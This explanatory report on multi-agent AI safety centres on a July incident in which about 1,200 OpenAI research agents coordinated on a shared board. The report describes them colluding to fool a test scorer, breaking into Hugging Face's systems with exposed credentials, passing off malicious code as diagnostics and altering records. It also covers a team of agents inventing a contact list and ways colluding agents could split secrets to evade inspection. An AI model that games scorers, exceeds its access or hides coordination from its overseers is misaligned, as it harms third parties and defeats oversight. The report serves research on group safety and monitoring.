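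The terms "centralised" and "decentralised" tend to blur five questions that had different answers here. OpenAI set each agent's task, but nobody set the group's common aim. Several coordinators assigned work, while many agents chose their own. The board held the information, and in principle any agent could issue a veto. Only OpenAI could stop the whole group, and it did not yet know what the agents were doing.

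A third possibility is that these were copies of a model that pursued high scores, and that they found one another while stuck on similar problems. This best explains why they joined, since nearly all the agents in the sample of 100 wanted to know about the scorer. It explains little about the group's structure, and it can't easily explain why agents helped others when their own scores could no longer improve, though training in collaboration may.

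"Swarm" is a reasonable name for the agents if it means only that many of them acted together. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CBS News that a swarm divides the work, leaves notes for the next agent and changes its approach when it is blocked. The OpenAI agents did all three, none of which requires a shared mind or the absence of coordinators.

### What the fall in activity shows

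At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to identify the attack's eleven most important coordinators, and all eleven were gone by early that day. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

The group lost many ordinary members as well as its leaders, and a board with far fewer agents would have been quieter in any case, so the loss of the leaders may not explain why the group collapsed. The attack had also turned up little that helped with the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was.

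Later events suggest that the group could replace its coordinators. On 13 July, another agent, CDA23, took on an important coordinating role and appears to have helped introduce the signed messages. The remaining agents also gained administrator access to the package store that day. Dochkina's much smaller groups likewise coped with the loss of their best-connected agent. Neither case shows whether a group of 1,200 would have recovered from losing only its eleven coordinators. To find out, researchers would have to remove eleven coordinators from one group and eleven randomly chosen agents from another, then compare the results.

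The board outlasted most of the agents that built it. A later set of agents rediscovered it and adopted the signatures. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. What the group had learned stayed in the store after the coordinators were stopped, available to any agent that came across it.

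### How far the evidence goes

The size of the group is among the better-supported findings. Wijk and colleagues linked 99 of 100 random messages to agents in their transcripts. They estimate that their data included a bit over 90% of the activity on the main board, though agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), published in November, still relies on their estimates of 1,200 and 700 agents and repeats their warnings about missing data.

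The group's structure is less certain. The researchers ran automated searches for team structures and large joint projects, but had no time to read and use much of the resulting analysis. The successor's 10% share compares two counts that used different methods to recognise an assignment. The researchers relied on AI agents for most of the reading, and they suspect the agents may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

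The agents' motives are harder still to establish, because the reasons an agent wrote in a transcript may not be what drove it. OpenAI also chose which dates the outside investigation covered, and it redacted some details, including the exact budgets. Wijk and colleagues consider the redactions unimportant to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

This was a single incident in unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products, and the test contained many tasks that agents could not complete as intended. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started. The transcripts cover only agents that encountered the board, so they cannot show how often a stuck agent looked for others and found none, or gave up on its own.

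## Does making each agent safe make the group safe?

Developers mostly train and test AI models one at a time. This is enough for groups of agents only if a group is safe whenever each of its agents is safe.

Making each agent safe makes the group safe in some ways but not others. If no agent ever deletes a customer's records, the group never deletes them either. But limiting how much each agent does may not keep the group's total at a safe level. Suppose each agent may send a supplier's website ten requests a second, which the site can easily handle. If 1,200 agents do this at once, the site gets 12,000 requests a second and may crash, even though every agent kept to its limit.

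Harmless actions can also combine to cause harm. For example, one agent reports that the backup is complete, and another reports that old files are slowing the system down. A third then deletes the old files, which the backup had left out. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) studies cases like this, in which individually harmless messages together support a forbidden action.

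### The case for safe copies

The idea that safe agents make a safe group is most plausible when the agents are copies of a single well-aligned model, one that reliably acts as its developers intend. The copies have the same values, so they have little reason to deceive or compete with one another. If one of them asked for help with a harmful plan, the others should refuse. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that using copies of one model reduces misalignment within a group.

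The July incident doesn't refute this, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not safe individually. OpenAI found that during training, the research model had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe systems outside its task.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model behaves the same way in a group as it does alone. A model responds to what it reads, and in a group it may read only a narrow assignment, or a discussion in which 20 other agents already agree. A model that would refuse to plan a fraud might still build a spreadsheet for one if nobody tells it what the spreadsheet is for. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that agents that would not spread misinformation on their own can still amplify a false belief together. Reid and colleagues write that making each agent safe does not guarantee that the group will be safe.

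### Three consistent agents, one inconsistent group

Even honest agents that reason correctly can produce a contradictory group decision. Suppose that three agents have to decide on an action, under a rule that allows it only if it is within the scope of their task and reversible:

| | In scope? | Reversible? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
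| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three agents vote on an action that is allowed only if it is both in scope and reversible. A majority thinks it is in scope, and a majority thinks it is reversible, yet two of the three agents reject it because each thinks one condition fails. No agent has contradicted itself, but the group allows the action if it votes on each condition and rejects it if it votes on the final verdict. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

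The dilemma need not be rare. It arises when one agent says yes to both conditions, another only to scope and the third only to reversibility. There are six ways to assign these positions to three agents. If each agent independently says yes to each condition with probability p, the chance of a dilemma is:

6 × p² × p(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = 6p⁴(1 − p)²

This is 9.4% when p is one half, and it peaks at 13.2% when p is two thirds.

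Voting on the verdict is the more cautious procedure. Any majority that votes to allow an action must also agree that it meets each condition, so this vote never allows anything that separate votes on the conditions would block. However, it also blocks more harmless actions. If an action meets every condition and each agent judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, separate votes approve it 94.5% of the time and a vote on the verdict 90.5%.

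Agents that share a board may never have chosen a procedure for combining their judgments. Suppose the rule is to act only if an action is both in scope and reversible. One agent asks the group whether the action is in scope, another asks whether it is reversible, and a third sees a majority answer yes to each question and goes ahead. The third agent has followed the rule, but most of the group would have stopped the action because they each answered no to at least one question.

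Perfect copies with identical information would never face this dilemma, but their votes would add no more protection than reviewers with identical blind spots.

### When a group counts as an agent

In the example, a group that votes on the conditions reaches a judgement that most of its members reject. This helps explain why some philosophers think a group can have views of its own. Tomašev and colleagues, drawing on List and Pettit, describe a group agent as a collective that acts as a coherent entity and may have beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members. A corporation is the standard example.

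A group can reasonably be considered an agent in its own right if it has some way to settle what it believes and wants, acts on the result, and resolves contradictions even as its members change. Influence among its members is not enough. A company with a working board of directors meets this test, but a financial market does not, because its prices combine many separate decisions without anyone settling on a common aim.

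Shared habits are not enough to make a group an agent either. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites research in which groups of language-model agents developed conventions that appeared in no agent's instructions. People who all drive on the left also share a convention, but that does not make them a group agent. In July, the small team that used a precedent to restore a missing file came fairly close to passing the test. The whole board of 1,200 agents did not, because it had no settled way to resolve disputes between coordinators.

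Whether a group is itself an agent affects how people can test it. If it is, they can present it with choices and see what it pursues. If it works more like a market, they would learn more by examining its rules and incentives.

### The same model, alone and in a team

The most direct way to test whether safe agents make a safe group is to give the same task to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. In ten of them, the agents acted as consultants on problems based on cases US federal agencies had brought against companies. For example, one client wanted to increase a bank's profits, and in the real case a lender had done this through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks involved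 writing software.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored ethics from 1 to 7, based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and the teams scored 2.92 points lower. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but it was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

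The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The team could continue without an agent that refused, whereas a refusal by an agent working alone would have ended the work.

With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the gap nearly closed in the consulting tasks and in one of the software tasks, but did not change in the other software task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

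Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, repeated the software tasks with more recent Claude models. In one, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program is supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 have sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14:

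14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000

The program therefore has to go over budget or miss at least half of the cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In the other task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone or in one team is evidently a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

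A missing coordinator can't explain these gaps, because each team had a project manager that divided the work among eight programmers. The programmers could not message one another. Compared with single agents, the teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing patients. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The sepsis gap averaged 24 points across all five models, but fell to four once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

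The AI model that labelled the transcripts for that analysis already knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels. The same behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Reviewing each programmer's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and one programmer took responsibility for the safety of the whole program and could change any file.

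The sepsis result may partly reflect teams giving more weight to their budget instruction, since a program that misses more sepsis patients also comes closer to its budget. The two studies share several researchers, many of them at Anthropic, and the evidence of a consistent gap comes only from Claude models.

Interaction can change agents' judgements even when nobody divides up the work. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) asked a small model whether to dismiss security alerts. For two nearly identical alerts, the chance of dismissal differed by about four percentage points when an agent decided alone and by 28 percentage points in a group of 12. However, the instructions rewarded agents for matching one another.

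### How groups fail

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, names three types of failure in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). In miscoordination, agents with a shared goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals act against one another. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that harm their own users or other people.

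The evidence is clearest for miscoordination. Cemri and colleagues attributed roughly a third of the failures they studied to it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). On conflict, *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents acquired anti-social traits after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. The July agents' joint attempts to fool a scorer are a real case of collusion, though not a controlled experiment.

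A 2025 analysis by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sorts failures into six types by how they arise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for the Australian government, reviews experiments on several of these types, including Barrak's on cascades and Weng and colleagues' on conformity. The figure for shared errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

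| Type of failure | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents build on another agent's error | Barrak found that a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents rarely corrected it |
| Communication failure | Agents misread or leave out information | Agents in Cemri and colleagues' study withheld information or failed to ask for clarification |
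| Monoculture collapse | Similar models fail on the same inputs | When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt the majority's view even when it is wrong | Weng and colleagues found this in a range of leading models |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know or intend | Cemri and colleagues see this as the cause of many communication failures |
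| Mixed motives | Agents pursue their own tasks and leave the group worse off | Chopra and colleagues' simulated companies depleted the fish they shared |

One case described in the follow-up fits several of these types. In mid-2025, four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and two Claude models, were planning an event in a public experiment called the AI Village. o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The mistake spread even though the models came from different companies.

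### When the incentives do the harm

Better agents may not make a group safer if the pressures on them would push almost any agent towards the same result. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued this in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one whose outcome depends little on which agents do which parts. Wars and economies are examples. In one of Critch's stories, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that can run without input from outside companies. Competition keeps them producing, and humanity eventually dies out, though no single person or AI system is the cause.

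One reply to Critch was that a company with aligned AI could join the same web, produce just as efficiently and use its resources for its shareholders' benefit. On this view, Critch's story needs misaligned agents, because Critch does not explain where an aligned company would start to act against its shareholders.

A simple example shows how aligned companies could still do harm. Suppose that ten companies can each use a polluting process that earns their own shareholders 5 but costs the shareholders of every company, including their own, 1. A company gains 4 by using it, whatever the others do. If all ten use it, each company's shareholders end up with:

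5 − (10 × 1) = −5

Each company's AI served that company's shareholders, yet all the shareholders lost. The reply still has some force, because the shareholders would all gain from an agreement to stop, and aligned AI could help them negotiate one. Much depends on whether they could enforce it before competition drove out the companies that held back.

Another reader thought that technical researchers could do more good, for now, by making AI systems do what their users intend. Critch's readers also asked for a detailed study of a single agent-agnostic process, with evidence that it exists. Researchers could test for this by replacing the agents while keeping the incentives the same. Critch's view would gain support if very different agents kept producing the same harm, but if better agents prevented it, the process would not be agent-agnostic.

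The upgrade from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was a small test of this kind, and the results were mixed. But those agents were cooperating on one job, so the results are weak evidence about competition across a whole economy.

### General intelligence in pieces

Tests of individual agents may also miss what a group can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Much safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single model, which its developer can test. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, that AGI may first arise from many narrower agents that pass work to one another.

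In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, four agents with different tools produce a financial report that none of them could write alone. Businesses could build such networks because cheap specialist agents are good enough for many tasks and standards such as MCP and A2A make them easier to connect. General capability might then appear even though nobody had designed or tested the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest running agents in controlled markets to limit this danger.

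One proposed sign of patchwork AGI is a network that routinely solves problems none of its members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental skills. Another is stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. The patchwork AGI hypothesis would fail if a single model became general first, and it would lose support if networks only did faster what their best member could already do.

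The evidence so far is mixed, because the agent teams that Kim and colleagues tested did far better than a single agent only on financial analysis. Single models have also improved a great deal since December 2025, which makes it more likely that one of them will become general before a network does.

A group could become dangerous long before it was generally intelligent. In July, one agent posted 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials on the board, and other agents built on one another's discoveries to break into the company's systems. Nobody knows whether one agent could have done this alone.

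### What individual safeguards still achieve

Some group failures begin with a single agent, and safer agents would prevent many of these. The search in the AI Village would not have started if o3 had not invented the list. Reid and colleagues point out that cascades also become rarer as individual agents become more reliable.

OpenAI's findings after the July incident suggest that individual safeguards can have a large effect. The company built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) from OpenAI's products instead of the simpler prompts the company uses in research.

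OpenAI measured this itself, on a test it designed after the incident, and no outside group appears to have confirmed the result. OpenAI's technical report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, the company's coding tool, in another. The wording "can drop" also allows for smaller effects in other conditions.

Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough for a very large group. If each agent has an independent probability p of attempting an attack, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is:

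1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the safeguards reduce p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. With 1,200 agents, the chance of at least one attempt falls from near certainty to 11%. With 30,000 agents, it is still 95%, although the expected number of attempts falls from 300 to three.

Three attempts are much easier to deal with than 300, unless the agents can share what they find. If they can, one success could be enough for the whole group, as when the July agent posted its 14 credentials. OpenAI could find out how much sharing matters by repeating its test with a shared board and checking whether the reduction holds once one agent has found a way in.

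## Can people understand what a group of agents is doing?

After the July attack, investigators could read almost everything the OpenAI agents had posted on their board, but still found it hard to work out what had happened. Evidence for why a group acts as it does comes from four levels: a model's internal workings, a single agent's reasoning, the messages between agents, and the behaviour of the group as a whole.

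### Four levels of explanation

A language model computes with activations, long lists of numbers that change with every token it reads. A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features that each track one concept. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, note that this now works for millions of features in large commercial models. Features might reveal that an agent is thinking about deception while its messages look harmless. But finding them requires access to the model, which a company usually won't have for a supplier's agents. Features also don't show how other agents will react to an agent's messages.

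Most current agents also write out their reasoning before they act. This text is often the easiest way to find out what an agent wants and believes, but the agent can be wrong about the group. The founder of the July board, for example, didn't realise that it had inspired the others.

Messages show what information passed between agents, but not always why. From the messages alone, the second personal mailbox on the July board looks like a copy of the first. But its creator's reasoning presents it as a new idea, so Wijk and colleagues believe it was invented independently.

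The group's overall pattern includes who writes to whom, how habits spread and how much effort goes into each project. This pattern can show events that no agent mentions, but not why they happened. For example, it can show that many July agents suddenly stopped on 12 July.

Suppose that the online shop's five agents approve a tax repair that breaks refunds. Each level might add something different:

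| Level | What a person might find | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the reviewer's model | A feature linked to doubt was active during the approval | Why the doubt didn't stop the approval |
| The reviewer's reasoning | It assumed that the tester had checked refunds | Whether it would have approved the repair anyway |
| Messages | The tester reported only on discount codes | Whether the reviewer read the report properly |
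| Pattern of the group | Reviewers approve almost everything within a minute | Whether the reviews are careless or the repairs are good |

### Information that no single agent holds

Even complete knowledge of each agent can leave out something about the group. Suppose that agents A and B each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the system deletes a file if exactly one of them picks 1:

| Agent A | Agent B | Does the system delete the file? |
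|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

The outcome depends on the parity of the two numbers, meaning whether their sum is odd or even. Someone who sees only A's number still has to give deletion a 50% chance, and the same is true of B's. Someone who sees both knows the outcome for certain. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so:

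I(A; Z) = 0 bits

I(B; Z) = 0 bits

I(A, B; Z) = 1 bit

Z is the outcome, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Synergy is information that sources provide only in combination, and redundancy is information that each source provides by itself. For example, if A and B always picked the same number, and the system deleted the file whenever that number was 1, either number would provide the full bit and the other would add nothing.

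A method called partial information decomposition splits the total into these parts:

total = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy

The parity example gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1, and the example with matching numbers gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.

An inspector who checked A and B separately would learn nothing about which files would disappear. Colluding agents could exploit this by splitting a password into two random-looking strings that are useless until someone combines them.

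### A test for structure beyond the members

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used synergy to test whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. He had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of their group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

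Agents that all behave the same way do badly at this game. Suppose ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 303. If they all guess 30, the total is 300, and if they all go up by one, it is 310. Three agents could go up by one while the other seven stay put, but they have no way to discuss who should move. Human groups solve the game reliably by settling into different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the instructions for the game. In the persona condition, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation, personality traits and values. In the third condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

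One of his measures compares the group with its separate members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error, the difference between its total and the target. Xₖ is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. The first term measures how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next, and the second adds up how well each agent's guess predicts that next error on its own. A positive score means that the group as a whole provides information that its members don't provide separately. A negative score doesn't rule out synergy, because if all ten agents share some information, the formula subtracts it ten times.

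Riedl also tested for synergy between pairs of agents, and measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. To check whether chance could explain the results, Riedl compared them with data shuffled to break the links between agents or between rounds.

| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy across all the games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
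| Stable differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next error | No | No | Yes |

Only the third condition produced agents that both took different roles and aligned those roles with the target. Some agents drew on their personas, including one that justified a guess near the middle with its experience of herding cattle. Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, although agents running on Qwen3, one of the three, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about the group's feedback. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, mostly failed to stop overshooting.

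The evidence for synergy comes from combining results from hundreds of games. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5% of games passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, which is no more than chance would produce. An overseer assessing a single group could not rely on this measure.

The extra structure also didn't clearly help the agents win, as success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better, which makes sense in a game where agents need a common aim and different roles.

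Riedl acknowledges that he used only one task and that some of his measures could miss synergy among more than two agents. He also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since very simple systems can have it. The test would be hard to apply to something like the July board, where agents worked on many projects and had no single number to get right. Even a clear positive result would show only that a group had structure, not what it was trying to do.

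### Finding the agent and the step that went wrong

When a group fails, people often want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that an invented fact, a misdirected message or a wrong tool call can pass through many rounds of work and cause further errors that hide the original one. As the logs get longer, searching them by hand becomes impractical.

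The Who&When benchmark of 2025 tested whether AI could find which agent caused a group's failure, and at which step. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, where the decisive step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have let the group succeed. The best automated method found the right agent about 54% of the time and the right step about 14% of the time. It used models that are now old, so current ones may do much better.

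Better models would not solve every problem, because some failures have no single cause. In the earlier example, three agents took steps that were harmless on their own but together deleted files that were missing from a backup. As in the parity example, the harm came from the combination, and changing any one of the steps could have saved the files. Picking the earliest step would put the blame on the agent that reported on the backup, even though its report may have been accurate.

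Changing one message and running the group again is a stronger test of what caused a failure. Najarro and colleagues point out that experimenters can do this because they can read and edit the notes and memory files that agents use. Agents may choose differently on each run, though, so one rerun proves little. Repeating a run of 1,200 agents over several days would also be expensive.

Tracing a message to its author also requires fairly complete records. On their second visit to OpenAI, when they had about 285 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. They traced three, and OpenAI later traced six with a more detailed search. With the nearly complete set of transcripts from their third visit, Wijk and colleagues could trace almost every message in a new sample.

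### Features from games of Diplomacy

Other researchers look for gradual changes in behaviour instead of single mistakes. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray one another. The model learned through reinforcement learning, with rewards for gaining territory. Two training runs produced 6,400 transcripts, and the main analysis used 900 from the run in which the model improved.

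Yan and colleagues fed the transcripts to a different model from the one that was playing, and used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from that second model's activations. Investigators could use this method on another company's agents without access to the models behind them. But it only finds patterns in the text, so it could miss a plan that a player never wrote down.

Single features were often too narrow to be useful, so the researchers grouped them into themes. One theme was the model correcting itself in mid-thought, and another was speaking like Napoleon, with royal titles. To test a theme, they showed AI judges one excerpt from early in training and one from late in training, and asked which came first. They then checked whether the judges did better when they knew the theme:

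| Source of the explanation | Explanations that helped the AI judges |
|---|---|
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 |
| An AI model that read summaries of the games | 3 of 14 |

The explanations were much less useful to people. Three experts rated the explanations based on summaries highly, but most of these failed the test with AI judges. In two user studies, Yan and colleagues found that some features helped people, but even those that seemed interesting and helpful could be "worse than useless". An overseer could feel well informed by such explanations and make worse judgements because of them.

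Investigators may need to read several agents' activations together to detect collusion. If two agents have divided a plan between them, each one's activations might look ordinary on their own, just as each number did in the parity example. Investigators would need access to both models and some idea of what joint pattern to look for.

### Does natural language make groups easier to understand?

Najarro and colleagues argue that groups of language-model agents behave in complex ways yet are unusually open to inspection. In older simulations of lifelike systems, such as grids of cells that follow fixed rules, each cell is easy to understand because it does very little. A language-model agent is far more complex, but people can read its messages to other agents and ask it why it did something.

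*Conversable Complexity* gives examples of how people can understand what a group of agents is doing, but does not measure how well they understand it. In one simulated society, researchers traced how news spread by reading the agents' stored memories. In another, called TerraLingua, an AI "anthropologist" pieced together the society's history from its logs and the objects its agents made.

The July board is a harder test, because nobody designed it for people to study. Its first message was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". A person can decode this with some background knowledge. The agents' usual tool listed messages in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put this one near the top. "PHASEONE" refers to the program the agent had to break into, and "ARV010841" to the flaw it had to use. "NO_CONSUMER" means no other part of the program used the flawed output, so the agent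 had no way to exploit the flaw.

The researchers never worked out what one agent meant when it asked another to find a way to "BIND_FORGE". They also assumed at first that "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was usually the name of one of the board's main coordinators. The agents had to fit their messages into folder names, and they already shared much of the context that a human reader lacked, so they probably didn't intend this shorthand to be secret.

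About 87% of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of files rather than written language. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but inspected far fewer.

Asking agents to explain themselves also has limits. Najarro and colleagues accept that an agent's written reasoning and its later answers can both be misleading, and recommend checking them against other evidence. Sometimes an agent can't know the answer. After a reset, for example, one July agent found its own messages on the board but did not remember sending them.

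Still, the July agents reasoned openly. They discussed cheating in plain terms, and a search for agents that had disguised their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning. If developers began to penalise agents for their reasoning, the agents might learn to hide it.

The case for natural language applies only while agents use it, and they may not always need it. Researchers have built systems in which models pass internal activations directly to one another. An observer could see that two such agents had communicated, but would have no words to read.

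Natural language makes a single exchange much easier to check, but a large group is still hard to follow. The July board held about 63,000 messages, not counting its files. At 30 seconds per message, a person would need about 530 hours to read them, or 66 eight-hour days.

### What it cost to understand the July group

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and about 37 years of full-time work to read them all.

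The researchers therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free and raised the researchers' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The researchers ran twelve searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert a human. In each search, an AI model went through every transcript, listed relevant passages and rated them from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers read selected excerpts and checked what they could. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

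Some of the AI analysts' work was easy to check. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the analysts helped estimate it from moments when an agent had seen the time. In about 139,000 test cases, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

The analysts' judgements were harder to check, and Wijk and colleagues call them "often-unreliable". One analyst missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. In one case, a July agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and described it as diagnostics. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the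 board had approved the submission.

Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the analysts, so the two groups may have had similar blind spots. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the analysts lying, but they could not rule it out.

Small parts of many transcripts were missing, and agents had altered some of the records. OpenAI had also deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, so the researchers couldn't test their explanations by changing a message and seeing whether the model behaved differently.

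After two visits, the researchers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They could piece together how the large projects had developed only on the third visit, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts. Their report came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

Wijk and colleagues say that without AI analysts, they could not have carried out an inquiry like this in the time they had. They also believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes. As a result, they are less confident about what happened in July than about simpler incidents, which people can investigate by hand.

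## Can a few people steer a network that has no leader?

Investigators needed weeks and a lot of AI help to understand the July group, but a person may not have to understand a whole group to change what it does. If agents adjust to one another, changing one agent's behaviour could change the behaviour of the rest. Control engineers have studied this in groups of robots, vehicles and sensors, and can calculate how far and how fast one agent's influence spreads.

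### Moving towards the neighbours

In this field, consensus means that all the agents agree on some quantity, such as a direction of travel. Suppose that the online shop's agents each decide how many requests a second to send to a supplier's website. Under the rule that Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007) describe in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent keeps moving its own number towards those of its neighbours, the agents it hears from:

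ẋᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is agent i's number, and ẋᵢ is how fast that number is changing. The factor aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i receives agent j's number and 0 if it doesn't. An agent at 8 with neighbours at 12 and 6 is pulled by +4 and −2, so its number rises at a rate of 2.

If the links run both ways and connect the whole group, every agent ends up at the average of the starting numbers. No agent has to collect all the numbers or know how many others there are. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give the example of a million agents that can each talk to only six others.

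Now suppose a person fixes one agent's number at 2 and makes it ignore its neighbours. The others keep following the rule, and their numbers settle only when all have reached 2. Engineers call the fixed agent a leader, although it gives no orders and the others don't need to know which agent it is.

A later note, *On graph theoretic results underlying the analysis of consensus in multi-agent systems*, corrects what it calls a "pretty serious mistake" in the 2007 paper. Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009) prove the result about leaders separately in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*.

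### Reach against precision

How quickly the followers come round depends on the leader's position. In a chain with the leader at one end, each correction has to pass through every follower in turn. In a star with the leader at the centre, every follower hears the leader directly. The equations in Rahmani and colleagues imply that a chain with n followers closes its most stubborn gap at this rate:

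slowest rate = 2 − 2cos(π/(2n + 1))

The time to close 99% of that gap is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, divided by the rate:

| Network with one leader | Slowest rate | Time to close 99% of the gap | Can the leader steer each follower separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
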